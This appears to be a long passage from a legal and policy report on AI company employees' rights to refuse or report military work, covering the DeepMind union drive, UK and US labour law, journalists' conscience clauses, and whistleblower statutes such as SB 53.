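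The 2017 Recommendation supports part of this argument. Under paragraph 42, states should accept that researchers' forming trade unions and similar bodies is legitimate and desirable, and these bodies should be able to support researchers' justified claims. But the paragraph does not mention the right to withdraw or specify what employers should negotiate about, which has become the main difficulty for staff at Google DeepMind in London.

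### The campaign at Google DeepMind

Union organising at Google's British offices began with ordinary workplace complaints. In August 2024 Unite, one of Britain's largest unions, announced a joint campaign with the Communication Workers Union (CWU) for recognition, which means that an employer accepts a union as the negotiator for a group of staff. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* (2024) cited the mass layoffs of 2023, repeated reorganisations, and concerns about pay and grievance procedures.

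The campaign at DeepMind had a different cause, Google's decision in February 2025 to drop its weapons pledge. Two months later the Financial Times reported that about 300 DeepMind staff were seeking to join the CWU, according to NDTV's *Google DeepMind UK Workers To Unionise Over AI Sales*. Tech Monitor, citing the same report, wrote only that about 300 people had taken part in discussions.

The CWU's members at DeepMind voted on whether to seek union recognition in April 2026, as Google was preparing to sign its classified agreement with the Pentagon (the month is from Gizmodo's *DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Following Google's Pentagon AI Deal*). The union said 98 per cent of them backed the bid. On 5 May the CWU and Unite wrote to Google asking it to recognise them jointly, according to Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026).

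Only CWU members took part in the vote, though some headlines described it as a vote by DeepMind's workforce. A company spokesperson replied that there had been "no vote to unionize", and Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, confirmed that the wider staff had not voted. The 98 per cent is evidence of agreement among the members, but without the number of members it is not evidence that most of the office agreed with them.

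The staff wanted Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore the weapons pledge and create an independent ethics body. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reports that they also wanted an "individual right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds". This is very close to the right to withdraw in the 2017 Recommendation, but it goes further by not requiring the project to be dual use or harmful to human welfare.

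Google rejected voluntary recognition on 19 May but offered talks through Acas, the state-funded conciliation service. The CWU welcomed the offer (*Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*, 2026), but the talks failed. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, later told WIRED that Google had left the matter to its human resources staff, who treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to the union's supporters and opponents. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026) summarises both statements.

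On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), a public body, for statutory recognition, which would compel the employer to bargain with them. The organisers told colleagues to expect a ballot in the coming months, and at the start of December they were still preparing for one.

The unions applied under easier rules. The Central Arbitration Committee's *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026) explains the changes, which took effect on 6 April 2026. To get an application accepted, a union must show that at least 10 per cent of the group it wants to represent are members, but it no longer has to show that a majority would probably support it. If the two sides can't agree on who belongs to the group (the bargaining unit), the committee decides. To win a ballot, the union needs a simple majority of the votes. Under the old rules it also needed the support of 40 per cent of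 everyone in the unit. In a unit of 1,000, that meant at least 400 votes, whereas now 151 are enough if 300 people vote.

A union can still fail to win recognition. In June 2026 the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) declared that the CWU was not entitled to recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge, more than a year after the union applied.

### How many people the union would represent

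Published figures for the DeepMind campaign range from 300 to 7,000, mostly because they count different people. The 300 were prospective members in 2025. The 7,000 are all of Google's British employees, a figure given as background in *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (Muvija M, 2026). Unite and the CWU have sought recognition for that larger group separately from the DeepMind campaign, and in November 2025 the arbitration committee published a page for their application against Google UK, *CAC Outcome* (2025). In May 2026, Google said it still recognised no union in the country.

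The DeepMind bid covers the London office. In May, press reports put the number of staff covered at about 1,000, and the CWU put it at "over 1,000". *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) gives 1,200, the size of the whole office. Rounding or hiring may explain part of the difference. But Bot Mutiny, summarising WIRED, describes the people covered by the November application as roughly 1,000 staff "in product-focused roles", so the bargaining unit may leave out some of the office.

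The boundary of the bargaining unit matters to the engineer with the targeting assignment. Someone in Google's cloud business who adapts Gemini for a ministry would probably be outside the unit and could not rely on anything the union won for it. Whether the unit includes managers is also likely to be disputed. British staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, could not agree with their employer on this, and Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) announced in October that the committee would decide. Unions often win such disputes. The committee ruled on 13 bargaining units in the year to March 2026 and accepted the union's proposal in nine.

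### Pay, hours and holidays

Winning the ballot would not oblige Google to negotiate over a right to refuse work. The recognition procedure in the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 limits compulsory bargaining to pay, hours and holidays unless the employer agrees to more. If the two sides can't agree how to negotiate, the committee can impose a method that a court will enforce. Even then, the employer only has to meet the union, consider its claims and reply.

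Two DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that management now makes this argument, after first trying to persuade staff that unions were undemocratic. Both were anonymous union supporters, and Steinhorn's article is sympathetic to them. But their account is consistent with Google's public statement in May, in which a spokesperson said the company had declined to bargain on "pay, hours and holiday" and did not mention the other demands.

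The unions have had to frame their requests in the same terms. Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asks staff to support bargaining over those three subjects, and the campaign's FAQ includes the question of whether this is too limiting. According to Unite, a recognised union can also consult the company about health and safety and redundancies, and raise "other issues of collective interest". The company would not have to negotiate about an issue just because the union had the right to raise it.

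The unions might still rely on the word "pay". A rule that nobody loses a bonus or a pay rise for refusing a project on moral grounds is arguably about pay, although it would not stop the company from dismissing someone who refused. The committee has read the word broadly before, holding in 2001 that it included an employer's pension contributions, but Parliament then changed the law to exclude them.

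A right to refuse harmful work should be easier for employers to concede than a say in what the company makes, because management would still decide what to make. British employers have long guarded that power. In 1976 shop stewards at Lucas Aerospace, an arms and aircraft supplier that was cutting jobs, proposed about 150 alternative products, including medical equipment, and management refused to negotiate over the plan. DeepMind staff make a similar demand when they ask Google to end military contracts.

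### What a voluntary agreement could add

An employer and a union can agree to bargain about anything. The 1992 Act's general definition of collective bargaining, unlike its definition of the compulsory kind, includes the duties of employment, the allocation of work and discipline, which all bear on refusing a project. A useful clause would specify which projects staff can decline, what other work they will get and who decides disputes. It could also set how much notice staff must give of an objection and how much notice the company must give of a military contract.

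Such a clause would need careful drafting, because British law presumes that an agreement between a union and an employer is not a legally binding contract. A term becomes enforceable mainly by becoming part of each employee's own contract, which usually happens because that contract refers to the union agreement. The term also has to be precise. A court could enforce "the company will not discipline an employee for declining work on weapons", but probably not "the company respects the conscience of its staff". Once the clause was in the contract, the engineer could sue to enforce it without the union's support.

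Google has little legal reason to agree, so staff would need to put pressure on it in some other way. The organisers told Steinhorn that DeepMind fears losing researchers who are hard to replace, and Liguori, the engineer who resigned in October, said that companies could not withstand a strike by the people who maintain their models. The organisers and Liguori all have an interest in making staff sound strong. Current and former employees told Nolan that staff had lost power since 2018 because of layoffs and spending on AI, and the organisers want to unionise before companies can claim that AI has made researchers replaceable too. Even so, the staff's position seems to have improved during the autumn. According to Steinhorn, Liguori's public criticism led DeepMind to start revising its lifelong non-disparagement clause, and some staff think the publicity also made management more cautious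 towards the union.

A strike would also have to be lawful. British law protects unions from being sued over a strike only if the dispute is mainly about matters such as terms of employment, duties or discipline. In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to apartheid South Africa, and the Court of Appeal held that the dispute did not qualify. Lord Denning suggested that it might have qualified if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from those broadcasts. In a later case, a judge in the House of Lords warned that a union can't turn any dispute into one about employment just by asking for a new term. A strike for a right to refuse would therefore stand a better chance in court than a strike to end the Israeli and American contracts, but an employer could argue that the union's real aim was to end those contracts.

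The staff's interests may also differ from the union's. Unite represents many workers in the British arms industry and campaigns to protect their jobs. In bargaining, a majority could trade the conscience clause for a pay rise, since most employees will never use it. An individual legal right would not depend on what colleagues were willing to give up.

### The new access rules and Prospect

At the end of October 2026, British unions gained a wider legal right to communicate with staff who are not members (Telecompaper, *Google signs worker access agreement with UK union Prospect*). Days later, Google agreed to let Prospect, a union for engineers, scientists and other professionals, recruit at its British offices, including the King's Cross site where DeepMind is based (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). The deal lets Prospect speak to Google employees across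 the country (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*).

The access agreement does not give Prospect recognition, so Google does not have to negotiate with it. The agreement does make it easier for Prospect to reach people who have never thought of joining a union. But the DeepMind application comes from two other unions, the CWU and Unite, and rival unions can complicate the procedure. If Google voluntarily recognised an independent union for some of the same staff before the committee accepted the application, that could block the CWU and Unite. Google has announced no plan to do this.

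Unions also get access to workers while a recognition case is under way. Parliament has changed the law so that this access will start when the committee accepts the application, rather than at the ballot stage. The change is due to take effect by the end of 2026. *Trade unions*, a summary by the law firm Hill Dickinson, reports that the government settled on one meeting every five working days, lasting at least 45 minutes and usually held in working hours.

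### Bargaining and protest under American labour law

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects American employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. An employer may not dismiss them for it, but their action has to concern their interests as employees. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, held that it did not protect nursing-home staff who had called a state hotline about excessive heat, because their concern was for the patients, not their own working conditions. AI engineers who object to a targeting system because of the civilians it might kill face the same difficulty.

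If an American union wins recognition, the employer must bargain over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". This covers more than the British list, but not every business decision. In 1981, the Supreme Court gave "product type and design" as an example of a choice that affects employment only indirectly. The choice of customers is similar, so a union could ask Google to drop a Pentagon contract, but Google could refuse to discuss it.

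A clause on refusing work is easier to defend as a condition of employment, because it concerns workers' duties and punishment. In a 1976 case about a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, the National Labor Relations Board held that management could write its own ethics rules but had to bargain over the penalties for breaking them. The board later changed its test, but by the same reasoning an AI company might be free to choose its projects and still have to bargain over what happens to staff who decline to work on them.

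Without such a clause, refusing one task is riskier than striking. American law generally protects employees who stop work altogether, but not those who stay on the job and decline part of it, which the board treats as a partial strike. DeepMind staff have considered "research strikes", in which they would stop improving Gemini but keep doing other work. These would probably be unprotected in California.

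A union contract can help an employee who acts alone in refusing work. In 1984 the Supreme Court considered the case of James Brown, a driver dismissed after refusing to take out a lorry because he believed its brakes were faulty. His union's contract said that drivers did not have to operate unsafe vehicles. The court held that someone who honestly and reasonably invokes a right in a collective agreement is acting together with colleagues, even when nobody else is present. An engineer who invoked a negotiated conscience clause could make the same argument.

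The Google cases did not establish how far the Act protects employees who protest about their employer's customers. In late 2019 Google dismissed five employees. Several had opposed its work for the American border agency, and one had written a browser pop-up that reminded colleagues of their labour rights. Google said they had broken its security rules. The board's prosecutors brought a case over two of the dismissals in December 2020 and later took up the others. The parties reportedly settled privately in 2022, so the board did not rule on whether the Act protected objections to the border contract.

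In April 2024 Google dismissed about fifty people after sit-ins over its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Some of them filed charges with the National Labor Relations Board that month, but as far as is publicly known, the board has not ruled. For most of 2025 it had too few members to decide any case. Those who occupied offices also have a weak claim, because the Supreme Court held in 1939 that employers may dismiss workers for seizing company premises. People who say they only watched would have a stronger one.

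According to CWA's *Alphabet Workers Applaud NLRB's Decision to Hold Google Accountable*, the National Labor Relations Board found that Google had unlawfully refused to bargain with the Alphabet Workers Union over a contract for staff employed through the outsourcing firm Accenture. Bargaining of this kind could help outsourced data labellers with their pay and benefits, though not directly with their objections to a project.

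The Alphabet Workers Union has mostly operated without formal recognition among Google's own employees. When it launched in January 2021 with just over 200 members, Bloomberg Government's *Why Google Workers Are Looking for That 'Union' Label* (2021) called it unlikely to seek recognition soon. Unions had filed only 247 petitions in the information industry in five years and had won about half. Without recognition, the union can still campaign freely about customers and products, but Google does not have to respond. The union's *Union Busting Myths* credits collective pressure with Google's retreat from Project Maven.

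### Journalists and the conscience clause

Journalists have sought a similar right for decades. The National Union of Journalists (NUJ), which organises in Britain and Ireland, has had a code of conduct since 1936 and holds that its members may refuse an assignment that would break the code. In 2004 journalists at the Daily Express, who objected to the paper's coverage of Gypsies, asked the Press Complaints Commission to protect staff who refused to write racist articles, but the commission declined.

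The union tried again at the public inquiry into the press that followed the phone-hacking scandal. In 2012 the inquiry's chair, Lord Justice Leveson, recommended that the industry and its regulator consider requiring a contract term that would protect journalists from discipline if they refused to breach the press code. Parliament did not make this a legal requirement. IPSO, the regulator that most large newspapers joined, has a confidential hotline for journalists under pressure to break its code, but the hotline helps them report that pressure more than it helps them refuse. In practice, a British journalist who turns down a story still depends heavily on the union's strength in that newsroom.

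American journalists have bargained for a narrower right. Many contracts negotiated by the NewsGuild, their main union, let reporters keep their names off a story. Newsrooms have sometimes withheld all their bylines at once as a protest. The publisher loses little, because the story still runs. An equivalent right for AI staff would let the engineer remove their name from a technical report but not leave the targeting project.

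France has gone furthest, with a 1935 law that journalists' unions had campaigned for. It entitles journalists to severance pay, as if they had been dismissed, when they resign because a publication's character or editorial line has changed notably in a way that harms their honour, reputation or moral interests. They receive at least a month's salary for each year of service up to fifteen, and a special commission sets the amount for longer careers. The law also covers journalists who leave when the publication is sold, a route that is easier to use because they don't have to prove any editorial change.

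The French clause helps people leave but does little to stop the change they object to. In 2023 staff at the Journal du Dimanche, a Sunday newspaper, went on strike for about 40 days against the appointment of an editor from a hard-right magazine. The editor took up the post anyway, and most of the journalists left on negotiated terms. A similar clause at Google would have let people hired under the weapons pledge resign with compensation after February 2025. That would have helped someone with little savings, but it would not have given anyone the right to stay and refuse the work.

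A French law of 2016 comes closer to that right. It bars employers from forcing journalists to act against professional convictions formed in keeping with the company's ethics charter, which management and staff representatives write together. How much a journalist can refuse therefore depends partly on what the staff negotiated. DeepMind's organisers could combine their own demands in the same way. If the weapons pledge were part of a union agreement, an engineer who refused to work on targeting could point to a text that Google had signed and could not change as easily as it changed the principles on its website.

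## Refusing and reporting under United States law

Few engineers at American AI companies have a union contract, so an engineer who refuses the targeting assignment has to rely on general employment law. The default is at-will employment, under which either side may end the job at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. Only Montana generally requires employers to have a good reason for dismissing someone who has completed a probationary period. In other states, an engineer fired for refusing needs an exception to at-will employment that covers the dismissal.

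Courts in most states have created a public-policy exception, which makes a dismissal unlawful if it violates a clear public policy. In an early California case, a court let an employee sue his employer for firing him because he refused to lie to a legislative committee. The policy was easy to identify because perjury is a crime. An objection to lawful work is much harder to connect to a policy, and states disagree about where the policy must be written down.

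### The physician and the saccharin formula

The leading case about a researcher is the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980). Grace Pierce, a physician, directed a medical research section at Ortho, a drug company. In the spring of 1975 she was the only medical doctor on a team developing loperamide, a liquid treatment for diarrhoea in infants, children and elderly people. The planned formula contained saccharin, an artificial sweetener that some scientists then suspected of causing cancer. The whole team agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States, and a version with less saccharin might have been ready in about three months. In late March, apparently after a directive from the marketing division, everyone except Pierce decided to go ahead with the original.

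Pierce objected in a memo. On 9 May she told her supervisor that continuing would violate the Hippocratic oath as she understood it. He took her off the project and asked her to choose others. Her salary would not have fallen, but she came to believe the company was demoting her. She resigned in June and sued.

Until Pierce resigned, Ortho had done roughly what the 2017 UNESCO Recommendation would later advise, letting her leave a project on grounds of conscience and offering her other work. But she wrote in her resignation letter that her superiors now thought her unproductive and unfit for promotion. Without deciding whether Ortho had forced her out, the court assumed that the company had ended her employment solely because of the dispute over loperamide, and asked whether that would have been unlawful.

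The judges held that an employee can sue if the dismissal is "contrary to a clear mandate of public policy". The employee must identify a specific expression of that policy in legislation, administrative rules, court decisions or sometimes a professional code of ethics, though probably not a code that serves only the profession's own interests. The court also distinguished a profession's recognised ethics, which may oblige someone to decline work, from an employee's personal morals, which give no protection.

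Pierce relied on the passage of the oath in which doctors promise never to do harm. The judges thought its general language did not prohibit research that involved no tests on people. Ortho had not yet applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test the drug on people, and the agency would have had thirty days to refuse. Pierce had also called saccharin controversial, not harmful, and her lawyer did not plan to ask a jury whether it was safe. The court therefore saw only a difference of medical opinion. It said the case would be "far different" if the FDA had refused permission and Ortho had insisted on testing the drug anyway.

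The court added that its opinion did not restrict an employee's right to refuse work on a project they believe is unethical. But it held that the employer may dismiss the person for refusing unless a clear mandate of public policy supports the refusal. Nobody could compel Pierce to do the work, but the law did not protect her job.

Justice Morris Pashman, dissenting in *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp*, agreed with the test but thought Pierce should have had a trial. He pointed to detailed codes on medical experiments, including the Nuremberg Code and the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki. He also rejected the majority's warning that one doctor's conscience could stop a project because, he wrote, Pierce had claimed only professional autonomy and Ortho had carried on by reassigning staff. He doubted that FDA approval was an adequate safeguard, since the agency might never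 learn that a safer formula was possible.

An AI company could use the majority's argument about the FDA and say that an engineer who adapts a model for a targeting system has not yet endangered anyone, because the armed forces test the system before they use it. Pashman's reply would also apply, because the engineer may know about faults that the military's testers would miss. The majority's reasoning is harder to overcome if the engineer accepts that the system works and objects only to its purpose.

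### An accountant and a deckhand

Diana Mariani, a licensed accountant, fared better in the Supreme Court of Colorado's *Rocky Mount. Hosp. & Med. Serv. v. Mariani* (1996). She worked for Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Colorado, a health insurer, and had complained for years about its accounts. In 1990 the company assigned her to work on documents about the benefits of merging with its counterparts in New Mexico and Nevada. She found no concrete benefits. By her account, her supervisor told her she would lose her job if she did not put figures on some. The company dismissed her in February 1991, citing a restructuring.

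Mariani relied on a rule of the Colorado State Board of Accountancy that forbids accountants to knowingly misrepresent facts or to subordinate their judgement to others. The insurer argued that ethical codes were too vague to give employers fair warning. The court disagreed and sent the claim back for a new trial, but it ruled that a code counts only if it serves the public and clearly requires or forbids a particular action. Judges must also weigh the public interest in the code against the employer's need to make legitimate business decisions.

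Mariani's rule came from a state board that legislators had set up to license accountants, and breaking it could bring professional discipline. Most AI engineers have no equivalent rule. A licensed engineer might be able to rely on the National Society of Professional Engineers' code, which includes a duty to withdraw from unsafe work, especially if a state board had adopted a similar rule. The Association for Computing Machinery's code would be difficult to use because it leaves the decision to a person's own judgement instead of giving a clear instruction.

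Texas protects much less. Michael Hauck, a deckhand, refused to pump his boat's bilges into the water after he saw a notice on board that it was illegal, and the Coast Guard confirmed this. He said his employer dismissed him for refusing. The company said it dismissed him because he had refused to swab the deck and keep a radio watch. In *Sabine Pilot Service Inc. v. Hauck* (1985), the Supreme Court of Texas let his case continue but limited the exception to employees who refuse to commit an act that carries criminal penalties. The employee must also prove that this refusal was the only reason for the dismissal. One judge thought at-will employment belonged "in a museum", and noted that the court could widen the exception later.

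The engineer would lose under this rule, because the targeting work is lawful. Even if it were unlawful, a manager who could show that poor performance also contributed to the dismissal would have a defence.

California, where most of the leading AI companies are based, is between these positions. Its courts require the policy to come from a constitution, statute or regulation, so a professional code alone is not enough. New York's highest court declined in 1983 to create a general public-policy exception and left the question to the legislature.

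### New Jersey's Conscientious Employee Protection Act

New Jersey's Conscientious Employee Protection Act (CEPA), passed in 1986, is one of the few American statutes that explicitly protect refusal as well as reporting. As printed in the New Jersey Legislature's *P.L. 1997, CHAPTER 98* (1997), it covers an employee who objects to, "or refuses to participate in", an activity that they reasonably believe is illegal, fraudulent or criminal, or goes against a "clear mandate of public policy" on public health, safety, welfare or the environment.

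One difference from *Pierce* is that CEPA can protect an employee who is mistaken. Under *Pierce* the employer's conduct must actually contravene public policy, while CEPA requires only a reasonable belief that it does. This could matter in a case like Dr Chelly's. The Superior Court of New Jersey (1996) considered his dismissal as director of cardiovascular research at Knoll Pharmaceuticals. He had wanted the company to tell the FDA immediately about raised liver enzymes in patients taking a trial drug, but federal rules required immediate reports only of reactions that were both serious and unexpected. The company told the agency some weeks later, when it knew of 13 such cases among 750 patients. The judges saw the dispute as another difference of medical judgement, and Chelly lost. He had chosen not to sue under CEPA, and they left open whether he would have done better under it.

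CEPA also protects an employee who objects only inside the company. Under *Pierce*, according to *CHARGE 2.11*, the New Jersey Courts' model jury instructions, employees must show that they expressed their disagreement sufficiently, for example by complaining to an outside agency. An engineer who quietly asked for another assignment might not have done enough.

### Whether UNESCO's texts could count as public policy

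The closest precedent for an engineer who wants to cite international soft law is the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Mehlman v. Mobil Oil Corporation* (1998). In September 1989 Myron Mehlman, Mobil's chief toxicologist, gave a talk in Tokyo to managers of the company's Japanese subsidiary. By his account, one of them told him that the subsidiary's regular gasoline contained more than 5 per cent benzene, which can cause leukaemia. Mehlman told them to reduce the benzene or stop selling the gasoline. Mobil suspended him soon after he returned and dismissed him that November, accusing him of misusing company resources for his wife's publishing business. A jury rejected this explanation and awarded him about $6.9 million.

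No Japanese law then limited benzene in gasoline, but the Japanese Petroleum Association, a private body, had a voluntary guideline limiting it to less than 5 per cent. The court held that this guideline was a clear mandate of public policy under CEPA. It noted that members felt obliged to comply, so the guideline worked much like government regulation, and that nobody at trial had disputed the danger.

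The judges also held that CEPA protects someone who objects to harm in another country, so it would not matter that the people at risk from the targeting system live abroad. Mehlman did not have to know about the guideline when he objected, so an engineer who had never heard of UNESCO when meeting with the manager could still cite its texts in court.

Mehlman's guideline set a numerical limit for gasoline, whereas paragraph 16 of the 2017 Recommendation describes when a researcher may leave a project and sets no standard for the project itself. This difference would probably defeat a claim based on paragraph 16 under the Supreme Court of New Jersey's ruling in *James Hitesman v. Bridgeway, Inc* (2014). A nurse had reported a suspected outbreak at a nursing home to health officials and a television station, and relied on the American Nurses Association's code of ethics. He lost because the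 code contained no standard for how the home should control infectious disease. Under that ruling, an employee must identify an authority that applies to the employer's activity.

The engineer's lawyer could instead argue that the dismissal violated a public policy protecting the freedom to withdraw. Courts have long protected employees punished for using a legal right, such as claiming compensation for an injury at work. Paragraph 16(b)(ii), on protecting researchers from retribution, would then apply directly to the dismissal. But the right to injury compensation comes from a binding statute, whereas the United States never ratified the Covenant and is leaving UNESCO. The judges in *Mehlman* also repeated that a "vague, controversial, unsettled" policy is not a clear mandate. The employer could easily argue that the Recommendation's "dual use" condition is vague, because the Recommendation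 does not define it.

On their own, UNESCO's texts would almost certainly fail the *Pierce* test, but they might support a claim based mainly on stronger legal authority. The United States has ratified the Geneva Conventions, which protect civilians in war, and has made grave breaches of them a federal crime. An engineer with evidence that a system could not tell fighters from civilians, and that the company planned to deliver it anyway, could cite those laws first and the UNESCO text second. Even this claim would be uncertain, because two judges in *Mehlman* dissented from counting a private association's guideline as public policy, and a court might be reluctant to question a military contract.

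### California and New York

California's Labor Code, section 1102.5(c), protects an employee who refuses to take part in an activity that would violate a state or federal statute, or a local, state or federal rule or regulation. According to a notice that California State University, San Bernardino gives its staff, an employer who retaliates may have to reinstate the employee. The protection is broader than in Texas because it also covers refusals to break noncriminal laws and doesn't require the refusal to be the only reason for the dismissal.

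The clause on refusing is still stricter than the one on reporting. Under subsection (b), printed in the California Legislature's *2024 California Code* (2024), someone who reports a violation needs "reasonable cause to believe" that one has occurred, but a California appeals court held in 2019 that someone who refuses must show that the activity would actually have broken the law. An engineer who reasonably but mistakenly thinks the targeting contract is illegal is therefore safer reporting it to a manager than declining the work.

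New York's labour law is more useful to an objector. Since 2022, section 740 has protected employees, and some independent contractors, who refuse to take part in something they reasonably believe is illegal or, even if legal, poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". An engineer in New York could rely on this protection if the targeting model kept misidentifying vehicles in tests. The company would reply that "the public" means people in New York, or at least in the United States. A New York court could follow *Mehlman* on harm abroad, but it would not have to.

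### Refusing on religious grounds

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 comes closest to protecting conscience for its own sake. It requires employers with at least 15 staff to reasonably accommodate an employee's religious beliefs and practices unless this would cause undue hardship. Under the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the Act, these beliefs need not be those of a church and include moral beliefs about right and wrong that a person sincerely holds with the strength of traditional religious views. A committed pacifist without a religion could qualify. Someone who objects to a particular government's foreign policy probably could not, because the guidelines do not treat political opinions as religion.

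For decades, courts let employers refuse a religious accommodation that would cost more than a trifling amount. In *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), the case of a postal worker who would not deliver parcels on Sundays, the Supreme Court held that the employer must instead show that the accommodation would substantially increase its costs in relation to its particular business. Resentment among colleagues counts only if it affects the conduct of the business, and hostility to religion does not count.

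A large AI company would find it hard to meet this standard if it could move the one engineer to other work. A start-up with a single military product could more easily show hardship. The employer may offer a transfer as the accommodation, and the employee cannot insist on a preferred alternative. In 1986 a federal appeal court took this approach to postal clerks who refused to handle draft registration forms.

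In *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981), the Supreme Court considered the case of a worker who refused to make weapons. Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, worked in an Indiana foundry that rolled steel for industrial use. When his department closed, the company moved him to one that made turrets for tanks. The company's other departments all made weapons too, so he asked to be laid off, and when the company refused, he quit. Indiana denied him unemployment benefits, and the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that this violated his freedom of religion.

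Thomas said he could make steel that might eventually go into tanks, but not the turrets. A fellow Jehovah's Witness saw nothing wrong with making turrets. The justices held that judges should not decide whether the line Thomas drew was reasonable. This would help an engineer who was willing to train a general model but not to adapt it for targeting. But Thomas won benefits from the state, not his job back. The Constitution's protection of religion restricts only governments, so he could not have used it against a private foundry.

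In 2026 the most visible religious objections were to using AI at work, not building it. Religion Clause's *Will Next Battles for Religious Accommodation Be Objections To AI?* (2026), quoting Business Insider, reports that Erin Maus, a software engineer and Unitarian Universalist, asked her employer in April to exempt her from using AI tools. She cited environmental and ethical objections that she linked to her faith, and consulted an employment lawyer and a local minister. Her employer agreed in mid-May. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI then drew more attention to such objections. The law firm Stinson advised employers not to reject a Catholic's request merely because the encyclical does not tell Catholics to avoid AI, since what matters is the employee's own sincere belief.

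Lawyers had expected such requests. In April, Bloomberg Government's *AI Religious Objections at Work Emerge as New Employer Concern* (2026) reported that law professors and labour attorneys thought companies should take them seriously after *Groff*. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog on AI and the law, argued that employers would probably have to grant them unless they could prove substantial increased costs. But Maus's employer granted her request voluntarily and no court ruled on it, so the decision sets no precedent. It does show that at least one employer accepted a religious objection that was largely ethical and environmental.

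MRA's *AI and Religious Accommodation*, a guide for employers, treats an older case as an early example. The EEOC sued Consol Energy on behalf of a coal miner who would not use a hand scanner to record his hours because he associated it with the "mark of the beast" in the Book of Revelation. A jury found for him, and an appeal court upheld the verdict in 2017. The precedent concerns a scanner with an obvious substitute, since the company had let workers with injured hands type in a number. The engineer's whole assignment is to adapt the targeting model, so the only real accommodation is different work.

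### Reporting danger to managers and the authorities

The engineer could also stay on the project and report it. Section 1102.5(b) of California's code protects employees who report to a government agency, or to someone in the company who has power over them or authority to investigate, even if reporting is part of their job. It therefore covers a safety tester who tells a manager that a model breaks a federal rule. But the report must concern a breach of the law, and the section does not list journalists as recipients.

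California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, goes further in protecting reports of danger. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power. They may not punish certain employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person in the company that the developer has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

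These protections cover only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes many safety testers but probably not an engineer adapting a model for a customer. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon. The definition excludes lawful federal government activity. This part of the Act would therefore not protect a tester who feared that the Pentagon would lawfully use the targeting model in a strike that killed many civilians.

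New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. An early draft protected employees who disclosed risks, but the version the legislature passed did not, so staff in New York depend on section 740.

The best protection for someone reporting the targeting project may be an older federal law on military suppliers. It forbids defence contractors and subcontractors to punish an employee who discloses a breach of law related to a Pentagon contract, gross waste, or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The employee may tell Congress, an inspector general, the officials who oversee the contract or a manager with authority to investigate. The law covers all employees, not only safety staff, but it does not protect refusing the work or telling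 the press. Passing classified information to a journalist can be a crime.

Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and members of the House introduced a matching bill. It would protect people who tell regulators, Congress or their own managers about a violation of federal law involving AI, or about a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security. Successful complainants could get their jobs back with double back pay, and employers could not make staff sign these rights away. As far as is publicly known, the bill had not become law by early December 2026. It would protect disclosing information, so it would not give the engineer a right to refuse.

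### OpenAI's exit terms and the "right to warn"

Contracts can also discourage people from speaking after they leave. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements with a lifelong non-disparagement clause, which barred them from criticising the company. They also could not reveal that the clause existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned, which for many was worth far more than their salary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on the company's governance team, left without signing and said the equity at stake was about 85 per cent of the family's net worth.

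Altman said that he was embarrassed by the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within days the company told former employees that it would not do so, and released them from the non-disparagement clause unless it bound both sides. But OpenAI made this change under public pressure, and no court had ruled on the terms, so another company could still try to pay a departing engineer to stay silent.

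Some laws limit such contracts. Federal securities rules bar companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop someone from reporting a possible securities violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission. SB 53 prohibits contracts that prevent covered safety staff from making protected reports. Neither rule gives former employees a general right to criticise a lawful product in public.

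In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated. They asked companies not to enforce non-disparagement terms against people who raise concerns about risk, to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. They also asked for protection for staff who share confidential information with the public after other channels have failed.

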